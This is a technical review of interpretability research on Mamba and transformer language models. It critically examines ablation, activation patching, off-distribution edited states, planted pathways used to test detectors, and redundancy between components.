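Jiang and Zhang's own experiments show how the work has changed since 2024. They ask whether the components that a probe picks out are the only ones that would produce an intervention's effect, rather than whether the intervention has an effect. They study the state sink, their name for the strong response of Δ to boundary tokens such as a newline or the start-of-text marker. It is named after the attention sink, the disproportionate attention that transformers give to the first token.

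To label the units, they measured each unit's input to the softplus function, averaged it over each of four classes of token, and subtracted the unit's average on other tokens. They counted a unit as responding to a class if the difference exceeded 0.5. A start specialist responds only to the start marker, and a dual unit responds to exactly two classes. In the largest models they tested, start specialists made up 29% of the channels in Mamba-1 (the original Mamba) but only 5% of the heads in Mamba-2. Another 35% of the Mamba-2 heads were dual.

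Jiang and Zhang preregistered their main predictions and experimental design. The design combined four models, six interventions, seven sets of units, six ranges of layers, four tasks and three random seeds, for a total of 12,096 combinations. They postponed two of the tasks and ran the remaining 6,048 combinations. Three of the interventions set the gate to zero, one or its mean, and two replaced Δ with zero or its median. The sixth turned out to be equivalent to closing the gate.

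Jiang and Zhang registered a prediction that at least three of four other measures of the sink would select many of the same units as their probe, with an overlap above 0.4. The prediction failed. The overlap was between 0.07 and 0.15, when chance alone would give about 0.05. Which units belong to the sink therefore depends heavily on the measure used, even before any ablation.

#### The effect in Mamba-1

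They measured damage as the rise in the model's loss, in nats. A rise of 1 nat means the probability of the correct token typically falls by a factor of 2.7. They then subtracted the damage caused by closing the same number of randomly chosen units.

In the smallest Mamba-1, with 130 million parameters, closing the gates of the start specialists in every layer raised the loss on the first eight tokens after the start marker by 3.76 nats more than closing random channels did. This means that the probability the model gave to the correct token fell by a further factor of about 43. The result was the same on Wikipedia text and on the Pile, a more varied collection. In a Mamba-1 with 2.8 billion parameters, the difference was 2.13 nats on Wikipedia and 1.64 nats on the Pile. So in Mamba-1 the probe finds channels that matter much more than most.

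Holding the gates open did far more harm, raising the smallest model's loss by 26.6 nats on Wikipedia text and 31.5 on the Pile. Jiang and Zhang take this as evidence that the effect acts through the model's selective gating. But an open gate removes less information than a closed one, since the channel's output still gets through. Assigning equal probability to each of Mamba's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8 nats. Most of the extra damage must therefore come from unwanted output that leads later layers to produce confident but wrong predictions, and the 3.76 nats is a better guide to how much the model relies on these channels.

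#### Two sets of heads with similar effects

In Mamba-2, the link between the probe's label and the damage is weaker. Jiang and Zhang compared the start specialists (set A) with a set of heads chosen for their high activation (set B). Each set contained 254 heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter model, with only 13 in both sets, and 251 heads in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with 11 in both. The table shows how much more damage closing each set did than closing random heads, measured in nats on Wikipedia text. A negative number means the set did less damage.

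| Model and tokens predicted | Set A | Set B | Shared heads only | A without the shared heads | B without the shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, after the start marker | 0.81 | 3.22 | 1.02 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | 1.21 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, after the start marker | 1.70 | 2.40 | 1.26 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 3.40 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Set B's effect is at least as large as set A's in every row, so the specialists are not the only set a researcher could have mistaken for "the circuit". But the sets are less independent than an overlap of 13 heads suggests. In the larger model, on tokens after the start marker, the 241 heads in B that are not in A did no more damage than random heads. In the smaller model, the same was true of the heads in A that are not in B. Only the last row shows two sets with no shared heads that each did more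 damage than random heads.

The smaller model provides the clearest evidence against the probe. The specialists outside the shared core mattered less than random heads, while heads the probe had missed mattered a great deal. Based on this comparison, Jiang and Zhang recommend a quick check in which researchers choose a second set of units with a different kind of probe, then ablate the units that appear in only one of the two sets.

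#### Similar responses, different functions

Second, Jiang and Zhang found that the pattern of responses across the dual heads was similar at the start marker and at newlines. The cosine similarity between the two patterns was 0.89 to 0.90, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction, compared with only 0.53 to 0.54 for the start specialists. This could mean that the dual heads handle both kinds of boundary in the same way.

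Ablation does not support this. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text, closing the specialists raised the loss on newlines by 7.42 nats more than closing random heads. Closing the dual heads slightly lowered the loss on newlines, leaving it 5.79 nats below the loss after closing an equal number of random heads. On tokens after the start marker, closing the dual heads left the loss 1.14 nats higher than closing random heads did. The dual heads therefore function differently at the two boundaries and can't replace the specialists.

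The contrast is much weaker on the Pile, where the newline effects were 1.57 nats for the specialists and 0.53 for the dual heads. The similarity score was also poor evidence, as Jiang and Zhang acknowledge, because random heads from the same layers scored 0.82 to 0.86. The dual heads do affect newlines once the specialists are off, since closing the specialists alone raised the loss on newlines by 7.50 nats and closing both sets raised it by 9.36.

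#### Changing Δ and suppressing the output

The probe selects heads by their values of Δ, so changing Δ in those heads should do damage if the probe has found the mechanism. Jiang and Zhang kept the set of units the same and changed only what they edited. These figures are the total rise in loss, in nats, on tokens after the start marker:

| Model | Δ edit labelled "zero" | Δ set to its median | Output suppressed |
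|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130M | 3.02 | 0.30 | 3.97 |
| Mamba-1, 2.8B | 1.71 | 0.39 | 1.87 |
| Mamba-2, 1.3B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.49 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.73 |

Suppressing the output of the Mamba-2 heads raised the loss on newlines by 3.74 nats in the smaller model and 7.32 in the larger one. Changing Δ, the signal that the probe used to find these heads, never moved the loss in Mamba-2 by more than 0.16 nats on either kind of token, so the effect depends mostly on the heads' output and very little on Δ. The size of the effect in the larger model also depends on the text, since the same edit raised the loss on newlines in the Pile by only 1.64 nats.

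The first column exaggerates the difference between the two versions of Mamba. In Mamba-1, the edit sets the step size to zero, so the state freezes, but in Mamba-2 it removes only the part that depends on the token and leaves the learned bias $b$. If the bias alone gives a step size of 0.1, a state with $a = -1$ still loses about 10% of its content at every token and still takes in new input. The Mamba-2 result therefore shows that the model works almost as well when these heads can't vary their step size from token to token, but not that it would work without their state. Replacing Δ with its median is probably a fairer comparison, and on these tokens it did little harm in Mamba-1 too.

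None of the six interventions edits the state directly. Suppressing a head's output removes both what the head has stored from earlier tokens and what it passes on from the current one. An experiment could measure how much of the 1.5 to 7.3 nats comes from lost memory by clearing the specialist heads' state just after the start marker and leaving their gates and step sizes unchanged.

Jiang and Zhang added the comparison of sets A and B and the comparison of Δ with the output while revising the preprint, so the registration doesn't cover them. They suggest that Mamba-2 behaves differently because each head has to use one step size for many channels. To test whether coarser units alone would produce the difference, they put Mamba-1's channels into random groups of up to 64 and labelled the groups instead. The share of start specialists stayed at about 29%, far above Mamba-2's 5%. This rules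 out grouping alone as the explanation, but the two models also differ in their training data and the size of their states, so the experiment doesn't show that the shared step size is the cause.

#### Retrieving a detail from a long text

Jiang and Zhang also tested whether the specialists matter for a practical task. They hid a piece of information in a text of 1,024 tokens and measured the model's loss on the answer, counting a trial as a success if the loss averaged below 3 nats per token. The 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 and the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 each succeeded in all 30 trials. With the start specialists closed, each succeeded in none, but with one random set of the same size closed, each still succeeded in all 30.

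A stricter control closed the units with the largest average response in Δ among those that weren't start specialists. At this length, Mamba-2 still succeeded in every trial, but Mamba-1 failed in all of them. The collapse is therefore specific to start specialists in Mamba-2 but not in Mamba-1, even though the probe's label otherwise worked better in Mamba-1.

These trials are weaker evidence about what the heads do. With the specialist heads closed, Mamba-2's loss on the answer was 9.7 nats per token, close to the 10.8 it would get by guessing uniformly over its vocabulary. A model that had forgotten the hidden detail but could still produce a plausible answer would probably do better. The heads are necessary for predicting the answer, but closing them could have disrupted the model generally rather than erased a particular memory.

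### Activation subspace bottlenecks

Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, used interventions to improve Mamba as well as explain it. They looked for a bottleneck, a place where too much information must pass through too few components. In a 24-layer Mamba with 130 million parameters, a method that divides the weights into sparsely used parts pointed to layer 20. A measure of how widely the model's processing was spread peaked at that layer.

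Within that layer, the researchers selected 668 "Delta-sensitive subspaces". These are numbered by the layer's 768 dimensions, so they seem closer to single units than to subspaces in the usual sense. The researchers chose those whose activity varied most across texts, rather than changing Δ and observing which ones responded. They then set each one to zero separately. This reduced next-token accuracy by at least 2% for each of 435 subspaces and made little difference for each of another 155. To steer the model, they multiplied the activity of the first group by 5 and the second by 2.

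The paper reports an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, with no tuning for individual tasks. The original Mamba gained most on an instruction-following test. In a separate comparison on the same test, however, steering layer 20 left accuracy unchanged at 72.5%, while steering random dimensions lowered it to 67.0%. This comparison shows that steering the chosen target does less harm than steering random dimensions, but not that it improves accuracy.

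Removing whole groups had surprising effects on next-token accuracy:

| What the researchers removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% |
| Layer 19 | 33.0% |
| Layer 20 | 77.0% |
| Layer 21 | 32.0% |
| Delta-sensitive dimensions in layer 20 | 78.0% |
| Randomly selected dimensions in layer 20 | 50.0% |

Sunku Mohan and colleagues conclude that layer 20 restricts the flow of information, which would explain why accuracy rises when it is removed. But they also report that amplifying the same dimensions helps, and that removing most of them one at a time hurts. An explanation that allows both amplification and removal to improve the model is hard to refute with either. A size-matched control is also nearly impossible, because any other set of 668 of the 768 dimensions would share at least 568 with the chosen set. A gain of 13.5 points from deleting a layer would be remarkable in any language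 model, so the result needs independent replication before it can support much.

The researchers also built a modified model, Stable-Mamba, to avoid the bottleneck. After they trained it from scratch, its score on a test of tracing long paths rose from 60% to 95%. They made seven kinds of change without testing each one separately, so the improvement can't confirm that the bottleneck was the problem.

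The paper also reports necessity and sufficiency scores for two kinds of circuit. The researchers built one kind from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct activity from a small number of active features, and identified the other with linear probes. They set each circuit's activity to zero and measured how much performance fell. They also copied each circuit's activity from a run on a reference input into the same layer of a run on a test input, and measured the change in the output.

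| Circuit | Effect size | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| From sparse autoencoder features | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| From linear probes | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The paper describes the procedure without a formula, but presumably the necessity score comes from the zeroing and the sufficiency score from the copying. A necessity of 0.72 might mean that the model lost 72% of its performance, or the scale might be different. The ranking is easier to interpret, since the autoencoder circuits score higher on all three measures. Sunku Mohan and colleagues conclude from the sufficiency scores that no circuit is enough by itself and that several must work together. That is plausible, but a copied circuit could also score low because its values conflict with the rest of the test run.

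The paper cites a 394.1% rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts, on prompts about facts as evidence that the autoencoder circuits are necessary. Elsewhere it gives the same figure for disturbing the Delta-sensitive dimensions. That figure is the rise for only one of the nine kinds of fact tested, the network that first broadcast a programme. Across all nine, the rise ranges from 46% to 475%. The same kind of test on GPT-2, a transformer, lowered perplexity for seven of the nine. The damage to Mamba is therefore real but very uneven, and neither this damage nor the scores for the two circuits can show whether layer 20 is a bottleneck.

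## Edited states that the network never reaches by itself

Holding Mamba's gates open revealed more about the model's failures than its normal operation. Milder edits raise the same doubt, because any edited hidden state may be off-distribution, meaning unlike any state the network reaches on natural inputs. Training has not shaped the network's response to such a state, so the network may fail even if the edited component does nothing important. It may also give the answer that the explanation predicts, but through a mechanism it never normally uses. This second problem is harder to notice, because few people look for faults in an experiment that came out as predicted.

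### How real values can make an unreal state

Copying values from a real run doesn't remove the problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose all of a network's natural states for some category lie within a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, one state is at the right-hand edge, $(r, 0)$, and another is at the top edge, $(0, r)$. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other, the result is $(r, r)$, at a distance of

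$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}.$$

This is about 41% further from the centre than any natural state. Each number occurs naturally, but the combination doesn't.

Grant and colleagues prove that every such swap stays within a set of states only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. The only convex sets that qualify are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Swaps can therefore move the state off a line attractor that lies at an angle to the units' axes. For example, if two units always hold equal values, replacing the first unit's value in (1, 1) with its value from (3, 3) gives (3, 1), which is off the line. Rotating the coordinates first, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does, can solve the problem for a straight line but not for a disc, because a disc keeps the same shape under any rotation. Resample ablation has the same problem.

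To see how common the problem is, Grant and colleagues compared natural and edited states in Llama-family language models, which are transformers. They edited states by adding the difference between two average states, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, or swapping subspaces found by DAS. For all three methods, the difference between edited and natural states was larger than the difference between two sets of natural states. They don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because a state can be unnatural in harmless ways.

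### Harmless and harmful divergence

An edited state that the network never reaches by itself is harmless to most claims if later computation ignores how it differs from normal states. Projecting the stored maximum out of the running-maximum pair left unit B at −0.5, a value it cannot reach by itself. But the pair's update uses only the sum of its two units, so when the pair next reads a 1, it moves to (0, 1), the same state it would be in if that 1 were the only input it had read.

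Later computation can also be unaffected by the size of a value. If it depends only on whether the value is positive, replacing a 9 with a 2 doesn't change the result, even if the network never produces that 2 alongside the other values in the state.

Harmful divergence, which Grant and colleagues call "pernicious", activates a pathway that natural inputs don't use. Their example is a small circuit with three ReLU units that outputs "A" if the sum of the units is above zero. Two natural states belong to class A and two to class B. The researcher subtracts the average B state from the average A state and adds the difference to each B state to try to turn it into an A state.

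| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The same edit changes the answer to A on both inputs, but through different units. The first edited state produces A through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. The second uses unit 1, as a natural A state does. Grant and colleagues describe the edit as working only through the hidden pathway, which is true of just one of the two states.

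An unnatural state can also produce the right answer in one context and a wrong one in another. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third answer, C, and a context signal that favours it. The edited first B state gives A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is above. No natural state gives C until the signal exceeds 1.25. In a recurrent network, later inputs supply the context, so an edit that looks successful at one step could cause an error many steps later.

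Whether divergence does harm also depends on what the researcher claims. The route through unit 3 is misleading if they claim to have found how the network normally reaches its answer, but it is not a problem if they claim only that they can control that answer.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

The concern first took a precise form in Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They built a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output:

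$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The network computes its output from unit 3, which holds $x$. Unit 1 also holds $x$, but it is "disconnected" because it has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output, but it is "dormant" because it stays at zero on every input.

Copying unit 3 from a source run with input 5 into a target run with input 1 changes the target's state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Copying along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, which doesn't involve unit 3, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 4 + 1 = 5. This edit picks up the difference between the runs in unit 1 and adds half of it to unit 2, where it affects the output.

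A milder version of this leak appeared in the running-maximum pair. The source state (7, 0) and the target state (3, 2) differ by 2 in the sum of A and B, which determines the pair's output, and by 6 in the difference between A and B, which doesn't affect it. Copying A alone raises the sum by 4, half of 2 plus half of 6, so the pair outputs 9 instead of 7. That mistake was visible because the output was wrong, but the leak in the three-unit network produces exactly the right output.

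Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2, a transformer. They used two-name sentences like those in the optimal-ablation experiment, where the model should complete each sentence with the name that isn't repeated. They used DAS to find a direction that stores whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched the residual stream and the hidden units of an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. The MLP has many disconnected directions because its 3,072 hidden units feed only 768 outputs, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect.

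Their main measure is the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that the edit removes. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% it has reversed on average.

| What the researchers copied | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
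| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't affect anything. Copying the entire MLP activation, which keeps the state natural within that layer, had the opposite of the intended effect. In the residual stream, all three edits worked. Every direction there can affect something downstream, so the researchers instead removed the part that doesn't affect three attention heads known to use the name's position.

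They also found an effective direction in an MLP whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In a larger GPT-2, they showed that using a rank-one change to an MLP's weights to edit a fact is approximately equivalent to an edit along one such direction. A successful rank-one edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in their preprint *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activity varies with the input in many directions, and that nothing in training keeps this variation out of the directions that later weights ignore. Even a faithful direction will therefore usually have an ignored part, so a test that removes this part can reject good explanations.

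Their example is unit 3 in the three-unit network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the readout, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along only the second part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. This removes 80% of the effect, even though everyone agrees that the direction is genuine.

This calculation depends on scale, because the patching formula assumes a direction of length 1 and the remaining part has a length of only about 0.45. Wu and colleagues suggest that rescaling would increase the loss, but calculating the output directly gives 5, which restores the whole effect. However, the supposedly illusory direction then passes the test as well. A single output depends on only one direction, and both candidates have the same remaining part once rescaled, so the toy network is too small to settle whether the test works.

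Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the experiments. An edit that flips 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right would normally count as finding nothing. The preference measure can also exaggerate an edit's effect, since a fall in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing half the preference. In the factual experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so each may have learned only to return one particular answer.

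The preference measure is less misleading here than the hypothetical example suggests. GPT-2 typically favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that preference on the logarithmic scale leaves about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with this effect would together flip the answer. The two groups also agree on much of the evidence. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues flipped about 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP.

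The remaining disagreement is partly about what the edit reveals. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-documented dormant pathway as interesting causal structure. It may be, but a pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs can't explain its natural behaviour. The direction found with random MLP weights is especially hard to attribute to anything the MLP layer had learned.

### Planting pathways to test the tests

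In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows which successful edits rely on an unused pathway. To create cases where this is known, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, preprint, September 2026) added such pathways to four transformer language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose either a verb that agreed with its subject or between the pronouns "he" and "she".

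The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a direction in the input to a later MLP layer and record its highest value on any benchmark prompt.
2. Add a unit that switches on only above that value and pushes the model towards an answer. Each modified model gets 24 of these.
3. Edit an earlier layer and see whether the model gives the intended answer.
4. Repeat the edit with the planted units switched off. If the answer flips, the edit had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

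The planted units leave the model's answers to the benchmark prompts unchanged. In some versions they write directly to the output, and in others they drive one or 64 existing neurons. In the hardest version they drive 128 neurons but keep each within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen tested ways of detecting wrong-mechanism successes across 928 configurations and about 1.4 million edits. They evaluated each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one (0.5 for guessing).

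| Detector | Single units leave their natural range | Every unit stays in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later units to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activity towards nearby natural activity, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural states failed to identify edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, nearest-neighbour distance and a related measure scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so these successes tended to lie closer to natural states than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger edit.

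The clamping test checks whether the edit's effect depends on unusual activity in individual later MLP neurons. The researchers record each neuron's range on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then rerun the edited model with every neuron held within its range and measure how much of the model's preference disappears. If the preference survives, the unusual activity wasn't needed to produce it.

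The high scores in the middle column are partly a result of how the edits were labelled. A newly added silent unit has a natural range of zero, so clamping it nearly repeats the operation used to label the edit. In the more informative last column, simple clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models, and its one excellent score, 0.94, came from verb agreement in GPT-2. Moving activity towards natural activity before clamping helped on both Pythia models, but it scored 0.48 on the pronoun task in Qwen, no better than guessing.

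#### What DAS finds when a shortcut exists

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that already contained planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways were visible in single units, 81–100% of DAS's successes got more than half of their decision margin from the pathways. On verb agreement, the share ranged from 0.2–7% in GPT-2 to 47–76% in Qwen. In-range pathways accounted for far fewer of the successes on the pronoun task, 6–25%.

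The pathways were deliberately made strong. An edit that pushed a unit one standard deviation past its threshold changed the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 20. The experiment therefore shows that DAS will use an easy shortcut if there is one, but it doesn't show that trained networks usually contain one.

Even when the researchers barred DAS from the directions that carried the real signal, it succeeded on 8–26% of pronoun examples with the visible pathways. At least three-quarters of those successes relied mainly on planted units. From the success rate alone, a researcher might have concluded that the remaining directions also stored gender.

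#### Looking in unmodified models

The results for the unmodified models were much more reassuring. The researchers counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than the model's typical preference on a natural prompt. Across full patches, average-difference edits and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task. When the researchers barred DAS from both its original direction and the direction along which the states varied most, it still succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of those successes was suspicious. The real signal probably spans several directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued.

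Qwen was the exception. Under the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement were suspicious, as were 10 of 71 on pronouns. These cases involved ordinary neurons, not silent ones, driven beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because later layers can react to the clamping itself, making an edit look more dependent on unusual activity than it is.

The reassuring results are also limited by what the criterion can detect. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80–94% of edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when single units left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed within it. An unmodified model could therefore rely on unnatural combinations of unit values that the check would miss.

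### What recurrence could change

None of these four studies tested recurrent networks, so the following is reasoning rather than evidence. A recurrent network feeds the edited state back into the same units at every later step. The state may return to a natural trajectory, settle on the wrong one, or move further from all of them.

An edit can make a test misleading even if the network later returns to a state it reaches naturally. Suppose a network stores each count as a separate attractor, and a swap meant to set the count to 5 leaves it at an unnatural state between 4 and 5. If the network then settles at 5 and gives five responses, the test has succeeded. But the edit only had to bring the state near the right attractor, because the network's own dynamics moved it the remaining distance. The score would overstate how precisely the copied subspace specifies the count.

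Movement away from natural states can begin invisibly. Consider a unit that is silent on all natural inputs and follows the rule

$$C_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.2\,C_{t-1} - 0.01).$$

If an edit raises the switched-off ReLU unit's activation to 0.04, it falls back to zero within nine steps. If the edit raises it to 0.1, it grows to 0.36 after ten steps and about 2 after twenty. A researcher who checked the output right after the edit could miss the difference. The Jacobian on the natural trajectory wouldn't reveal the risk of this growth either, because the unit's slope is zero while it is off.

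Plain recurrent networks may be less prone to the construction that Makelov and colleagues found. In a GPT-2 MLP, at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the output, because the MLP has four times as many hidden units as outputs. A recurrent matrix is square, so every direction can affect the next state, though the matrix can shrink some directions so much that they barely affect the next few steps. In a state-space model such as Mamba, the readout changes with each token, so content that has no effect on the output at one token may affect it at a later one.

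The clamping test would also need adapting for recurrent networks, because the later units a researcher would clamp are the same units that carry the stored value. Suppose a swap changes a count from 3 to 5. If the researcher then holds each unit within the range it has after three items, the clamp may erase the new count along with any unnatural activity. The ranges would have to come from the same point in the task, in runs where the count really is 5.

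Such comparisons are easy in counting tasks, because a network that has actually read five items can serve as the reference. After the swap, the researcher could feed the edited network and the reference network the same inputs, and record the distance between their states at every step and any units that become active in only one of them. The planted-pathway results suggest that activity in those units would be more informative than the distance.

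### Keeping edited states natural, and what it costs

One remedy is to project each edited state back onto the region that natural states occupy. In the three-unit ReLU circuit above, Grant and colleagues move the edited B state to the nearest point between the two natural A states. Unit 3 turns off and the circuit no longer answers A, which exposes the false success. But the edited second B state, which had worked through unit 1, moves to the same point and also stops giving A, even though that point lies exactly halfway between the two natural A states. Projection can therefore remove a valid success along with a false one.

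Grant and colleagues also propose a test that separates out the unnatural part of an edit, adds it to a range of natural states and checks whether the output changes. In a small feedforward network that Liu and Chen built, the test wrongly flagged 4% of harmless edits at a threshold that caught 90% of harmful ones, while distance measures wrongly flagged 93–100%. In the language models, its scores varied from 0.23 to 0.87. The test can also miss harm that occurs only in the original context, because it adds the unnatural part to other states.

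#### The counterfactual latent loss

Instead of repairing an edited state afterwards, a researcher can train the edit to produce more natural states. The counterfactual latent loss, which Grant introduced in earlier work, adds a target state to the training of DAS. For a swap that should leave the count at 5 before the trigger, the target $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$ would be the average of natural states in which the network has read five items and no trigger. If $\hat h$ is the edited state, the loss is

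$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\mathrm{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat h \cdot h_{\mathrm{CL}}}{\lVert \hat h \rVert\, \lVert h_{\mathrm{CL}} \rVert}.$$

The first term is small when the states are close together, and the second lowers the loss when they point in the same direction. The researcher multiplies this loss by a weight $\epsilon$ and adds it to the usual DAS loss, which measures whether the edited network gives the predicted answer.

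In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, small values of $\epsilon$ brought edited states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. Grant and colleagues then tried a version of the loss that applies only to the subspaces under study, using a small feedforward network that sorted artificial states into ten classes. Training with this loss alone reduced the divergence along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% in both cases.

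Maps trained on one group of classes and tested on another were more accurate with the counterfactual latent loss than with the usual loss. Across 30 trained maps, differences in divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in this transfer accuracy. Those maps came from only three kinds of training, though, so some of the correlation may reflect other differences between the losses.

The method needs natural examples of every combination of values that an edit might produce. These were scarce in the dataset for the Llama experiment, so the researchers generated a suitable example for each swap. If two values never occur together naturally, the edit has no target. Averaging can also fail, as in the ReLU circuit, where the average A state is the same halfway point that the circuit doesn't classify as A.

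If the two runs differed only in their count, copying the whole source state would satisfy both losses, so training should also include pairs of runs that differ in phase.

#### Penalizing unusual activity later on

The counterfactual latent loss reduces both harmless and harmful divergence. Liu and Chen tried a more targeted penalty on GPT-2, training DAS to avoid unusual activity in the layers after the edit. On the pronoun task with visible planted pathways, the penalty cut the share of successes that depended mainly on those pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

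The penalty helped much less when the researchers barred DAS from the genuine signal. DAS succeeded less often, but 92–100% of its remaining successes still relied mainly on planted pathways. The penalty can steer a search towards the natural mechanism only if the search can reach it.

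## Redundancy, compensation and matched controls

Even an edit that keeps the hidden state natural can lead to the wrong conclusion if several components do the same job. Suppose a network stores one bit in two units, which are either both 1 or both 0, and outputs 1 if their sum exceeds 0.5.

| Starting state | Intervention | Sum afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | None | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Remove either unit | 1 | 1 |
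| (1, 1) | Remove both units | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | None | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Patch a 1 into either unit | 1 | 1 |

Both units always contribute to the sum, but one active unit is enough to put it above the threshold. A researcher who only removed single units would therefore conclude that neither matters, while one who only patched them would conclude that either controls the output. If the threshold were 1.5, removing either unit from (1, 1) would change the output, and patching a 1 into one unit of (0, 0) would not. An ablation that has no effect shows only that the network can do without that component while everything else is available.

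### Why patching and ablation disagree

In the preprint *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves when the two interventions can disagree. The theorem concerns a network that chooses between two answers by the sign of a score,

$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\,\alpha_i(x).$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is the activity of component $i$ on input $x$, $\beta_i$ is how strongly that activity affects the score, and $s_0$ covers everything else. Let $x_B$ be the input whose run the researcher edits and $x_A$ the input that supplies the patch. The two interventions change the score by

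$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\bigl(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\bigr), \qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B).$$

The effect of patching depends on the contrast between the two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on the component's level on one of them. Either effect can be larger. The ablation in the theorem edits the weights to remove a direction from what a component writes, which deletes one term from the sum.

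The proof assumes that the components' contributions are additive, that deleting one component leaves the others unchanged, and that the readout is linear. A plain recurrent network meets these conditions if the researcher removes a unit just before a linear readout. It generally doesn't if the researcher removes the unit several steps earlier, because the activity of other units can then change in response.

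In the two-unit example, the score is the sum of the two units' levels minus 0.5. At (0, 0), removing a unit does nothing because its level is already 0, but patching in a 1 raises the score from −0.5 to 0.5 and changes the answer. At (1, 1), removing a unit also changes the score by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, but the answer stays the same.

Khemais also constructs a case where patching and removing a component give different results on the same input. The score is the sum of two components, each of which contributes −0.5 on the edited input and 1 on the source input. The edited run starts at −1. Patching either component raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer, while removing either raises it only to −0.5. The remaining component still contributes −0.5 after the removal, so it has not compensated for the loss, though a researcher might think it had.

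Khemais tested the theory on small transformers that looked up values by key. A marker showed whether the query was the key itself or a fixed substitute for it. In one network, patching the output of the first layer's MLP flipped 85% of answers, yet ablating the weights there left 57% of answers correct. This fits the theorem, but the patching and ablation results disagree only partly, since ablation lowered accuracy from at least 95%, the minimum for networks chosen for analysis. The result also doesn't clearly show redundancy, because the search found only one place where a patch was sufficient.

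The additive assumption often fails in these networks because removing an attention head changes the input to the MLP that follows it. Across 39 ablations in five networks, the theory's predictions became less accurate as this interaction grew (rank correlation −0.83). A cutoff that had separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 ablations failed when Khemais applied it to all 39.

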